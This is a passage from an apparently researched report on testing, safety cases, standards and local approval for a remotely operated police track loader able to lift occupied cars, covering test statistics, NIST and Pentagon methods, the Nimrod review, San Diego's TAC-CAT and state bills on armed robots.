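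Testing in deliberately difficult scenes can save more work than simulation does. Suppose the crew makes its mistake only when a passenger is hidden in the car, which happens in 1 callout in 50. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 1,000, the crew must fail in fewer than 1 in 20 of those scenes. Showing this would take 60 clean runs with a hidden passenger, compared with 3,000 clean runs of ordinary callouts.

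The saving depends on two new assumptions. The first is that nothing goes wrong in the easy callouts, which the testers have to support with other evidence. The second is that hidden passengers turn up in 1 callout in 50. If they turn up in 1 in 10, the same 60 runs support an overall failure rate of only 1 in 200. The department rarely has good data on such frequencies, so it should calculate the result for the highest plausible frequency.

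### Standard tests for response robots

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has worked with the standards body ASTM International to develop tests for police and rescue robots. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* lists 50 methods for ground, aerial and aquatic robots in ten categories, including mobility, dexterity, sensors, radio communications, safety, autonomy and operator proficiency. For example, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* covers sustained speed and belongs to a group of mobility tests that also covers stairs, slopes, gaps and towing. NIST refines the test equipment at robot competitions and validates the methods in exercises at responders' training sites.

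Each test measures performance on a simple task using standard apparatus, so a buyer can compare robots that different people tested in different places. NIST's *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods* (2022) expresses mission success as the robot's capabilities plus the remote operator's proficiency. The tests can therefore show that an expensive robot performs badly when a department's own officers operate it.

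NIST's tests are less useful for showing that dangerous failures are rare. In one task, the operator has the robot break glass nine times. Even if every attempt succeeds, the failure rate could still be as high as 28 per cent. That is good enough evidence for choosing between two robots, but far too weak to show that a machine that can crush someone is safe. NIST also lets the user set the pass mark, at least in its companion tests for drones, so a buyer learns little from a certificate stating that a robot "completed" the tests without seeing the scores.

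The loader is too big for the ground tests, which cover robots of up to 500 kilograms, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016). The loader weighs nine times as much. A department could build larger versions of the courses, but it couldn't compare its results with anyone else's. None of the ten categories deals with using force against people, so a robot that places its claw precisely could get top marks for dexterity even if its operator places the claw on an occupied car.

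The European Land Robot Trial tests larger machines on rougher ground. More than 20 international teams took part at the Thun military training area in Switzerland from 15 to 19 June 2026. *ELROB 2026* (Kolb, 2026) lists five scenarios: driving in convoy, carrying loads, scouting open country, finding unexploded munitions, and search and rescue, including evacuating casualties. The organisers wanted to compare how mature the teams' systems were under realistic conditions.

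None of the scenarios involved force against people. The casualty scenario comes closest to the loader's work, since a robot that collects a wounded soldier also has to handle someone who may be unable to get out of its way. Kolb's account, published by the Swiss defence procurement agency, is evidence that the teams tried these tasks, but it gives no scores or failure counts. A buyer would have to ask each team how often its robot got stuck or needed rescuing.

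### How the US military tests autonomy

The Pentagon's guidance is more relevant to the use of force because it covers weapons. Developmental tests check whether a system works as its designers intended, and operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. The September 2025 guidebook and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cover developmental tests. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests.

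The September guidebook states that no single method provides enough evidence. It recommends combining analysis, simulation and live tests, and repeating them as the design changes. It does not cover commercial systems that are not intended for military use, or the automation of tasks on machines that people operate. The loader's self-driving upgrade could fall under both exclusions, so a police department would have to choose to apply the guidebook's methods.

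One idea worth borrowing from the operational manual is a set of test data that the developers never see, containing both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The police department could film its own streets at night and in rain, keep the recordings from the maker, and use them to check each version of the person detector. If the maker obtained the recordings, it could train the detector on them, and a good score would no longer be evidence that it works on anything new.

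The other is a list of measures for people and machines working together. Testers record how quickly the system responds, how often it does something nobody intended, whether users can predict its actions, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. These measures would suit the loader well.

The military documents are less complete on force against people than they first appear. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, and it requires realistic testing to reduce the chance that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon attacks something its operators did not intend. But testers under the operational manual also assess lethality as a quality of the system. The manual's explanation of system safety mentions unnecessary harm to users, equipment and other systems, but not to bystanders. Its measures do not include whether force was necessary, which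 is what a police department most needs to know.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. Many four-legged robots now learn to walk through reinforcement learning in simulation, so a buyer cannot assume that the military has an approved way to test one.

Two proposals for faster testing need care if applied outside the military. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety policies because the risk to life is different when a machine has no crew. A police robot mostly endangers people outside it, so removing the driver does little to protect them. The Pentagon was also reorganising its work on autonomous weapons in late 2026. One task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks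 to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If superiors judge the task force by how quickly it deploys robots, it has a reason to pass them in testing.

### When an update voids the results

Retraining a neural network may change its response to any picture, whereas engineers can usually trace the effects of replacing a hydraulic hose. Suppose the old detector missed 20 of 1,000 people in a test set and the retrained one misses 12. Those 12 might include 5 people whom the old detector found, perhaps all of them in wheelchairs. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions' results for each person as well as their averages.

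Retraining a network can produce a different one even when the data is the same, according to the operational manual. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean runs are evidence only about the software version that completed them. After an update, the count restarts at zero unless engineers can explain why the change could not affect the result.

Software that keeps learning in service is worse still, because every test result is out of date as soon as the software adapts. The September guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might not notice until it refused to cross a dirt road. The police department should not allow the loader to learn during use.

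Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to retest a weapon after any change, to make sure that critical safety features still work. If the weapon can enter new operating states, testers must examine its behaviour in each of them, and a change in how it moves between states may require them to repeat operational tests on the whole system. A police department could scale its own retesting in a similar way:

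| Change to the loader | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Identical replacement hose | Pressure and leak test |
| New camera | Video delay, the person detector and staged encounters with hidden people |
| Retrained driving network | The secret test data, simulation, the track and a sample of staged encounters |
| New rule for handing control back to the operator | Staged encounters with every operator |

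The runtime monitor limits how much retesting a new driving network requires. If the monitor's code, laser scanner and brakes stay the same, the evidence that it stops the loader in time still applies. The September guidebook recommends separating critical software from other software in this way.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the armed services not to repeat safety reviews of anti-drone systems for the same use "unless a material change creates new risk". The order does not cover ground robots. Skipping a repeat review makes sense when a system hasn't changed, but when learned software changes, nobody knows whether the change created new risk until it has been tested. The police department should therefore treat every retraining as a material change, and its contract should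 forbid the maker from installing retrained software without notice.

### Testing the operator and the robot together

Testers should use ordinary operators from the department and schedule some runs at the end of a long shift. Attacks on the radio link and the software need their own tests. Testers should measure at least four things about the crew.

Testers measure the operator's response time by having a dummy move or an actor raise his hands at a moment she cannot predict, and timing how long she takes to release the switch. They should report the slowest responses as well as the average. If she usually reacts in one second but takes three seconds in 1 run in 20, the crew should plan for three. With a three-second response and a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a loader moving at 2 metres per second travels 7.6 metres before it stops. Someone walking towards it covers another 6.9 metres in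 that time, so people have to stay 14.5 metres away. If the operator takes two seconds, the distance is 10.9 metres.

Testers measure how often a crew misses bystanders by hiding dummies behind cars and in doorways and counting how many the crew reports. Some runs should have no dummies, to catch a crew that reports people who aren't there. Crews will probably do better in these tests than in real operations, because they look harder when they expect to find someone. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. The department can reduce this problem by occasionally hiding a dummy during routine training.

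Tests for choosing the wrong tool should include scenes where the right choice is to wait and talk. Otherwise, operators learn that the testers expect them to use the claw or the gas. Two assessors from outside the unit should judge each choice from the recording, without conferring, and see only what the operator could see at the time.

To test whether an operator will refuse an unlawful order, an officer of real rank plays the commander, stands beside her and tells her to have the robot lift the car to teach the man a lesson. Milgram's participants obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room, so an order from an unfamiliar actor over the radio would be too easy to refuse. Other runs should include lawful orders that sound harsh, because otherwise operators may pass by refusing everything. The department should tell its crews that such tests happen, but not when, and should never punish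 an operator for a mistaken refusal during one. If 20 operators each face one unlawful order and all refuse, up to 14 per cent of similar operators might still obey. Repeating the test on the same 20 would add little evidence, because they will recognise it.

### A staged test for the example loader

The test recreates the siege the department wrote its rules for, with the gunman in his parked car and residents leaving the building in front of him. The testers drain the car's fuel, tint its rear windows and put a dummy at the wheel. An actor in another building voices the gunman through a loudspeaker in the car. Other actors play the residents from behind concrete barriers.

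The testers carry out 120 runs with every operator in the department, varying the car, the light and the weather. Each run takes half an hour, for a total of about 60 hours. In half of the runs, chosen at random, a child-sized dummy lies in the rear footwell. The testers also choose some of the other events at random, and the crew does not know which to expect.

| Event | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
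| **A child is hidden in the car** | The crew blocks the car without touching it until an officer has reported on every seat and footwell, and never lifts it with the child inside | Any contact before that report, or any lift with the child inside |
| **A neighbour walks out** from behind a van 5.6 metres ahead, at 1.6 metres per second, while the loader drives at 2 | The loader stops before the dummy reaches it | Any contact |
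| **The gunman gives up** and a motor opens the driver's door | The operator stops all movement within 2.3 seconds in at least 95 per cent of runs | More slow stops than that, or any stop that takes over 4 seconds |
| **The residents are already safe** when the loader arrives | The crew keeps the block in place and the negotiator keeps talking | The crew uses the claw or the gas |
| **The commander orders a lift** before anyone has seen the back seat | The operator refuses and gives the reason | She starts the lift, even if a limit stops it |
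| **The commander orders gas** while the loader is blocking the car | The operator refuses. When testers later tell her to press the trigger, the valve stays shut | She obeys the commander, or any of the harmless test gas escapes |
| **The radio link fails** while the loader is blocking the car | The loader stays where it is and, once the link returns, waits for a new command | It moves before that command |

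Apart from the slow stops that are allowed, a single failure ends the series. The engineers or trainers find and correct the cause, and the count starts again from zero. The department keeps the record of the failed series. Testers who want to allow one failure must decide this before they begin, and they then need about 95 runs with the child instead of 60 to support the same limit.

Sixty error-free runs with the child support a limit of 1 callout in 1,000 for this one mistake only if hidden passengers are present in no more than 1 callout in 50. The department has to state and defend that 1 in 50 figure in its safety case, the structured argument that the loader is acceptably safe. It also has to allow for crews having more reason to look during the test, where they find a child half the time, than they will at a real siege.

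The test is also demanding. A crew that breaks the passenger rule in 1 such scene in 100 has only about a 55 per cent chance of passing all 60, while one that breaks it in 1 in 1,000 has a 94 per cent chance. If a crew fails once in 60, the department needs more runs to tell whether the failure was bad luck or the crew is dangerous. Until it has them, the loader should go out without its claw.

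## Writing and judging the safety case

The safety case is the explanation of why the rules, limits and test results make the loader safe enough to lift a car with a person inside. Someone other than the writer has to decide whether it is sound.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, for example that the loader will stop before it hits a person walking towards it. Evidence is what somebody measured, for example that the loader travelled 2.4 metres on a level track before stopping from 2 metres per second. The argument connects the two. Here, the sensor detects people 6 metres away, and the loader and the walker together cover only 5.1 metres before the loader stops.

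Assumptions are conditions that the argument needs but that nobody has shown to hold in the situation at hand. Here they include level ground and a walking speed of at most 1.6 metres per second. On a 5-degree downhill slope, the loader and the walker would cover 7.1 metres, so the claim would be false even though the measurement on the track was correct.

A large safety case has a main claim that rests on smaller ones, and those rest on evidence. Many engineers diagram this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has boxes for claims, reasoning and evidence, but a short case fits in a table.

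### A short case for the example loader

The top claim is that the loader is acceptably safe when moving an occupied vehicle under the stated rules. "Moving" means raising one end by up to 30 centimetres, because the department's rules forbid the operator to push, roll or completely lift an occupied car. Suppose the civilian oversight board has agreed to two limits that define "acceptably safe". The chance that a lift accidentally kills or seriously injures anyone must be below 1 in 1,000, and the loader must not increase the danger to any person who threatens nobody.

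The argument is that a lift can go wrong in four ways. The crew may lift when it should not, the loader may raise the car too far, something may fail halfway, or the loader may hit a person in the street. Each supporting claim rules out one of these.

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The crew lifts only when the rules permit it** | Staged encounters with hidden passengers, surrenders and unlawful orders, judged by outside assessors | A passenger is hidden in no more than 1 callout in 50 |
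| **2. The loader never raises a car too far or tips it** | Measured lifts of light, heavy and unevenly loaded cars on the steepest permitted slope, and failure rates for the safety circuit | The metal where the claw grips can bear the load |
| **3. A fault, a lost link or an attack leaves the car held still** | Lifts during which testers cut the engine, the oil pressure and the radio, and attacks by an independent tester | The crew can put supports under the car before leaking oil lets it sink |
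| **4. The loader hits nobody outside the car** | Stopping distances on every surface, operators' reaction times and searches for hidden dummies | Officers can keep the street clear |

### Where the case breaks

Even if all four claims are true, the man in the car could still burn to death. The hazard analysis listed a pierced battery and a torn fuel line, and none of the four claims covers either accident, so the argument that a lift can go wrong in only four ways is false. The department needs a fifth claim about fire, with its own evidence, such as results from test lifts of scrapped electric cars.

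The staged test is also weak evidence for this top claim. Lifting the car is not the right response in any of its seven events, so the test measures whether the crew holds back. The testers cut the radio link while the loader was blocking the car, but not while it was holding one in the air. A department could pass the whole series without lifting a car with a dummy in the driver's seat, and it would know almost nothing about how a lift affects a person's neck.

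The risks allowed by the four claims also add up. If each claim allows one serious accident in 1,000 lifts, together they may allow four, which is four times the board's limit. Each claim would have to allow no more than one in 4,000, and showing this by counting alone would take about 12,000 lifts without a serious accident. Similarly, if the tests support each claim with 95 per cent confidence, they guarantee only 80 per cent confidence that all four are true, because the four doubts of 5 per cent can add up.

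The board's second limit fails for a different reason. The staged test leaves open a chance of up to 5 per cent that the crew breaks the passenger rule when a child is in the car. This figure falls to 1 in 1,000 only when it is averaged over all callouts, most of which involve cars with empty back seats. Averaging doesn't change the risk to the girl in the back seat, which could still be as high as 5 per cent.

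Finally, two of the department's rules conflict. An officer must see every seat and footwell before the operator may lift a car, but officers must stay behind cover while the loader approaches an armed man. If the car has tinted windows, the crew may be unable to follow both rules. The top claim might then be true only because the crew never lifts a car, in which case the department has no reason to buy the claw.

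It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that the loader is acceptably safe when *blocking* an occupied vehicle without touching it. Blocking removes the dangers of a slipping car and a pierced battery, and the staged encounters tested it directly. The department could put the loader into service for blocking and leave the claw in the workshop until it has evidence about lifting.

### Methods for autonomous and learning machines

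UL 4600 is an American standard that requires makers of autonomous products to write a safety case. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published it for products that work without a human driver supervising them. The case must address topics including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and interaction with people. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* reproduces the standard's scope, which includes foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors. A case for a police robot would therefore have to cover someone throwing a sheet over its cameras.

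UL 4600 has mostly been used on roads. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the lists in the first edition covered light road vehicles, although many of the items also suit other ground vehicles. The third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Aurora, which began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, has named UL 4600 among the sources for its safety case.

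UL 4600 fits the loader badly. It has no pass mark and offers no guidance on human supervision or control, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. A person drives the loader now and would supervise it after the self-driving upgrade, so a central question is whether she would notice a mistake in time. The standard leaves that question to the department. Its scope also describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a robot could meet all of them and still be unsafe.

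The University of York, in England, has published two free guides. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with a single learned component, such as the loader's person detector. Developers work through six stages while they build it:

1. **Scope.** They state what the detector does in the loader and which hazards it affects.
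2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable targets, such as how many crouching people it must find at 8 metres.
3. **Data.** They show that the training and test pictures match the streets and the light in which the loader will work.
4. **Learning.** They justify the type of network and how they trained it.
5. **Verification.** They test it against the targets with pictures that played no part in training.
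6. **Deployment.** They check it again on the loader, with its real cameras and computer.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies all six stages of AMLAS to a component that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake for them. According to the paper, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. The car existed only in a simulator and drove under narrowly defined conditions. The paper is very useful to anyone writing a first safety case because it is a complete public example, but it is not evidence that AMLAS makes real vehicles safer.

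*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which people label examples and training ends before the system goes into use. AMLAS therefore suits the person detector, but not a robot dog that learned to walk by trial and error or software that keeps learning in service.

The companion guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole machine and its surroundings. The current edition came out in July. Under SACE, developers describe where the system will work, find the situations in which it could do harm, and show what it does when it leaves its intended conditions. Preston, Sujan and Habli explain that the York team designed SACE to work alongside AMLAS, so an AMLAS case for the detector would become one branch of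 a SACE case for the loader. It is less clear where developers have used SACE in practice, and a department should ask any maker that cites it for a finished case on a comparable machine.

Developers of robots for nuclear sites favour limiting a safety case's claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology elsewhere, according to *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025). If only the driving becomes automatic, this approach would save the department from arguing again about hydraulic valves. But the upgrade also changes the operator's job from driving to watching, so the new case has to include her, even though she is not an autonomous part.

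### Which standards and laws apply

No standard described so far fits a police machine that deliberately touches an occupied car. Each one supports part of the safety case and leaves the department to argue the rest itself.

| Standard or law | What it can support | What it leaves out for the loader |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO 10218** | Limits on contact with people | Law enforcement and military use |
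| **ISO 13849** | Reliability of the stops and the lifting limit | Whether 30 centimetres is the right limit |
| **MIL-STD-882E** | Ranking accidents and naming who accepts the risk | Deliberate force, and the consent of bystanders |
| **NIST and ASTM tests** | Comparing robots and operators | Ground robots over 500 kilograms, and force against people |
| **UL 4600** | The structure of a case for self-driving | A pass mark, and human supervision |
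| **Directive 3000.09** | Reviewing autonomous weapons | Police departments |
| **EU Machinery Regulation** | Safety requirements for ordinary machines | Machines specially made for the police or the military |
| **EU AI Act** | Duties for some police software | Software that steers a purpose-built police machine, in most cases |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027 and excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The exclusion depends on how the maker designed the machine, not on who buys it. The regulation therefore covers an ordinary track loader owned by the police, and probably a robot dog that the maker also sells to factories, but not a loader that the maker designed around a ram, armour and a gas dispenser.

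Conversions are harder to classify. Under the regulation, someone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not foresee may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protection. A police workshop that armours a standard loader could therefore become its legal manufacturer, or the armoured loader could count as an exempt police machine. A European force should get a written legal opinion before the workshop starts.

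Article 2 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police have no blanket exemption, and an army robot that moves to police work comes under the Act. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these duties will apply to law enforcement from 2 December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes profiling people in criminal investigations but not steering a vehicle or lifting a car.

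AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, but only if the product is covered by one of the laws the Act lists. One of these, the Machinery Regulation, exempts machines built specifically for police use. As a result, none of the high-risk duties might apply to the loader's driving network, although they would apply to similar software in a warehouse truck.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took most of the AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that strict rules are necessary because people can die when AI that protects them fails. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved, not dropped.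 Which view is right depends on what the Commission writes, but neither outcome would help people near an exempt police loader.

In the United States, none of the schemes in the table certifies that a police robot can use force safely, though it is difficult to rule out that some other American body does. The Federal Communications Commission authorises radio equipment, so a maker may truthfully advertise a federal approval that concerns only the radio. If a maker calls its robot "certified", the department should ask which body issued the certificate and which standard, software version and use it covers. A certificate that does not mention force against people is not evidence that the robot can use such force safely.

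### A safety case that reassured everyone

On 2 September 2006 Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft with a completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, told nuclear engineers how it had gone wrong. The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturer. The crews and mechanics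 at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off at a slide presentation. Forty per cent of the risks had not been properly closed off, including the one that killed the crew.

People involved made a deeper mistake than carelessness by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Someone who already believes a system is safe tends to collect evidence that agrees. People could have treated the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as warnings, but they came to see them as normal because none had caused a disaster. A police department could make the same mistake after a hundred callouts in which its loader hurt nobody.

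Lord Cullen heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases before the Nimrod case, when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. He was told that railway companies relied on consultants to write them and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the ground. Haddon-Cave also had seen GSN argument diagrams that were yards long, and he warned that their complexity gave people false comfort. The top box already contains the claim that the system is safe, so the person filling in the boxes below has a reason to make them support it.

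Despite this strong criticism of how people write safety cases, Haddon-Cave called them invaluable when properly used. He proposed shorter ones, written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the machine. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to direct attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. A new name would probably change little by itself. Involving operators and maintainers is more practical, because a mechanic who has seen the loader's claw slip on wet paint knows something that no consultant will find in the maker's documents.

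### Making the case harder to fake

The usual remedy is to appoint an independent assessor, but that is not enough. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and the Nimrod review criticised QinetiQ too. An adviser is not really independent if it depends on the project team for work or reads only what the team sends.

For the loader, the city should hire the assessor and pay her the same fee whatever her verdict, from a budget that the police do not control. She should have had no part in writing the case, and she should be free to talk to the crew alone, choose tests that the maker has not seen and publish her opinion. The department's own staff can still write the case, as Haddon-Cave wanted, while an outsider judges it. He also recommended institutional independence. According to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the British government accepted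 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new military airworthiness authority.

The second remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, a term from philosophy for a reason to stop believing something. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) proposes that confidence in a claim should grow as people remove specific reasons to doubt it, not simply as they gather evidence for it. For the loader, one doubt is that the officer who reported the car empty may not have been able to see the footwells. The department can investigate this. It might require officers to photograph each footwell, or forbid the lift if they cannot do so safely.

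Recording doubts can also become a formality, because an author can appear thorough by listing ten trivial doubts and answering them all. The assessor should therefore be able to add doubts to the list, and only the assessor should be able to close one that concerns a possible death.

Even a sound case can become wrong after approval, so the department should decide in advance which events would lead it to withdraw approval. UL 4600 includes safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in use. The loader's case depends on a passenger being hidden in no more than 1 callout in 50. Suppose the department agrees to suspend the claw if crews find hidden passengers in two or more of the first 20 callouts. If the true rate is 1 in 50, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the department will suspend the claw through bad luck. If the true rate is 1 in 10, the chance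 of suspension is about 61 per cent. The trigger would therefore miss the error fairly often, so the department should keep counting after the first 20 callouts.

Other triggers don't require statistics. The affected function should go out of service the same day if the crew touches an occupied car with the loader before anyone has checked the back seat, the maker installs software that the safety case does not cover, or a brake test exceeds the stopping distance in the safety case. The department must write down these triggers before it buys the loader, because afterwards the people who recommended the purchase will have a reason to explain each event away.

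### Ten questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should put these questions to the person who will sign the case, then ask the crew some of them separately. If any answer matches one in the right-hand column, the department should not use the loader for that task until it has fixed the problem or narrowed the claim.

| Question | Answer that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| **1. What exactly is the claim?** | "The loader is safe", with no task, place or software version |
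| **2. Who wrote the case?** | The maker or a consultant, and the operators have not read it |
| **3. How much risk is acceptable, and who agreed?** | Nobody set a figure, or only the police agreed to it |
| **4. Which hazard could kill someone without making any supporting claim false?** | The reviewer finds one that the author had not considered |
| **5. Which controls are unfinished?** | Any control against a death, even if the department plans to add it later |
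| **6. Which evidence comes from this machine doing this task?** | None, because it all comes from other models, easier tasks or the maker's demonstrations |
| **7. Which assumption matters most, and what if it is wrong?** | Nobody has worked it out, or a plausible error would break the agreed limit |
| **8. Where are the failed tests?** | There were none, or the maker keeps them confidential |
| **9. Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what doubts remain?** | Nobody outside the project tried, or a doubt about a possible death is still open |
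| **10. What would make you withdraw the loader, and who could do it tonight?** | The department would decide at the time, or only the official who bought it could |

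## Deciding whether a police force may have the robot

In 2026, San Diego's city council accepted the TAC-CAT, an armoured track loader that officers can drive remotely, with much less information than a safety case would provide. A council can learn from a safety case how dangerous the loader is, but it still has to decide whether its police should own one.

### What San Diego told its residents

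San Diego's ordinance on surveillance technology covers the TAC-CAT because it carries cameras, so the police wrote an impact report and a draft use policy, dated February 2026. The city's Privacy Advisory Board approved the machine in April, and the council approved it unanimously in July. Garrick reported that a private group, the San Diego Special Weapons and Tactics Association, is donating it.

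The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* is clearest about who may use the robot. Anyone involved in responding to an incident can request it, but the SWAT commander or another SWAT member must approve each deployment, and only trained SWAT officers may operate it. Staff inspect the drive system, hydraulic breaching tools, communications and video before and after each deployment.

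The policy barely covers the use of force. It lets the crew breach barriers and release chemical agents, but does not specify who decides to release gas, how much to use in a room, or what warning the people inside must receive. It does not mention moving vehicles, the most dangerous thing a loader with a claw could do. It commits the unit to strictly observing "all citizen rights", which gives an operator nothing specific to follow.

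The documents contain no test results and no description of how the machine responds to a lost radio link. The impact report's section on the machine's track record covers the history of police armoured vehicles in general and gives no figures. Residents would have learned more from an account of the standoff in which the police had already used a borrowed TAC-CAT.

These gaps exist partly because the ordinance concerns surveillance, so the police wrote at length about who can see the video and where they store it. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera said he would not have voted for the TAC-CAT without the privacy board's support. A privacy board is well suited to judging whether the cameras will film the neighbours, but its members need not know about hydraulics or tear gas, and nobody in the published process was responsible for asking engineering questions.

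The impact report also compares the TAC-CAT only with other armoured vehicles, such as the BearCat truck and surplus military MRAPs. It does not consider a smaller robot, borrowing Riverside County's machine again, or managing without one.

### A robot with a seat in it

The draft policy first describes a compact robot for areas that are "too dangerous, too small, or too unstable for personnel". Garrick reports that an officer can operate the TAC-CAT from inside. A machine with room for an officer cannot enter a space too small for that officer, so the two descriptions cannot both be right.

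The policy itself supports the press account. A few lines after the opening, the department calls the TAC-CAT "man-operated or remotely operated" and lists protecting SWAT officers and civilians from gunfire as a purpose. The opening reads like a description of a small scouting robot, and someone may have reused the text. The policy also provides for audio recordings and a removable memory card, while the impact report describes a machine with no microphone and an internal hard drive.

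The mismatch matters for the use of force as well as for accuracy. A gunman can kill an officer in the cab, so that officer may have a claim to self-defence that a remote operator lacks. The officer may also see and hear things that a remote operator would miss. The department therefore needs separate rules on force for driving the machine from the cab and for driving it remotely, but the policy has none. A resident who read only the policy's opening paragraph would have pictured a robot small enough to fit through a bathroom door, and might have seen little reason to attend a public meeting about it.

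### Local approval in California

AB 481, which California enacted in 2021, requires police to get approval from their city council or county board before they seek, acquire or use military equipment. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024), this equipment includes remotely piloted ground vehicles and weaponised vehicles of any kind, and the public must have a chance to comment.

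AB 481 applies to gifts and loans as well as purchases, so a department cannot bypass the council by accepting a donation. At least 30 days before the hearing, the department must publish a proposed policy that covers the equipment's capabilities, authorised uses, training, oversight and complaints. The council may approve the equipment only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect the public's safety and rights.

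A council that took the first finding seriously would want more evidence than a comparison with bulkier armoured trucks. But the law does not require test results or an account of how the machine fails, so a council could follow every step without learning the loader's stopping distance.

San Francisco's 2022 debate over lethal robots arose from AB 481, which required the police to submit a policy for equipment they already owned. They had 12 working robots, according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022). The proposed policy allowed deadly force by robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was adequate. A police spokesman said the department had no specific plan to use robots this way and expected such cases to be rare. The supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco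 police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). Days later, after a public backlash, they reversed the decision.

The law worked in one important respect, because San Francisco debated robot bombs before any emergency, whereas Dallas police improvised theirs during a siege. The supervisors learned from the backlash what residents would accept, but not whether police would have used such a robot carefully. They based neither vote on a test.

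Public pressure has changed other local decisions. Oakland's police dropped a request to use robots armed with shotguns, and Los Angeles delayed a vote on a donated robot dog by 60 days over surveillance concerns. New York's police cut short a trial of robot dogs in 2021 because of public opposition, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Mayor Eric Adams brought one back in 2023. A new mayor can therefore reverse a city's refusal, which is one reason campaigners want state laws.

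### Five bills and one loader

According to the latest available records, none of the five state bills below had become law. They differ most in whether they restrict the police at all.

| Bill | Who is bound | Which weapons count | Are police exempt? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Massachusetts H.5444** | Everyone except the military, some contractors and holders of waivers | Devices designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure, including tear gas | Only for explosives, for destroying property when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and for some training | Passed the House and stalled in the Senate |
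| **New York A399** | Everyone except some defence contractors and developers | Much the same, with stun guns and flamethrowers named | Only for explosives, related training, and destroying property during an imminent deadly threat | Sent to committee in January 2025 |
| **New York S3049** | Police agencies only | Any device designed to injure, and any use of a robot that could injure | No | In committee in April 2025 |
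| **California AB 2681** (April 2024 version) | Everyone except the military, some contractors and developers | Devices designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure, including stun guns and tear gas | As in A399 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| **California SB 93** | Private individuals, with exceptions for research, film props and competitions | Firearms, other deadly weapons and devices designed to incapacitate | Completely | Failed in February 2026 |

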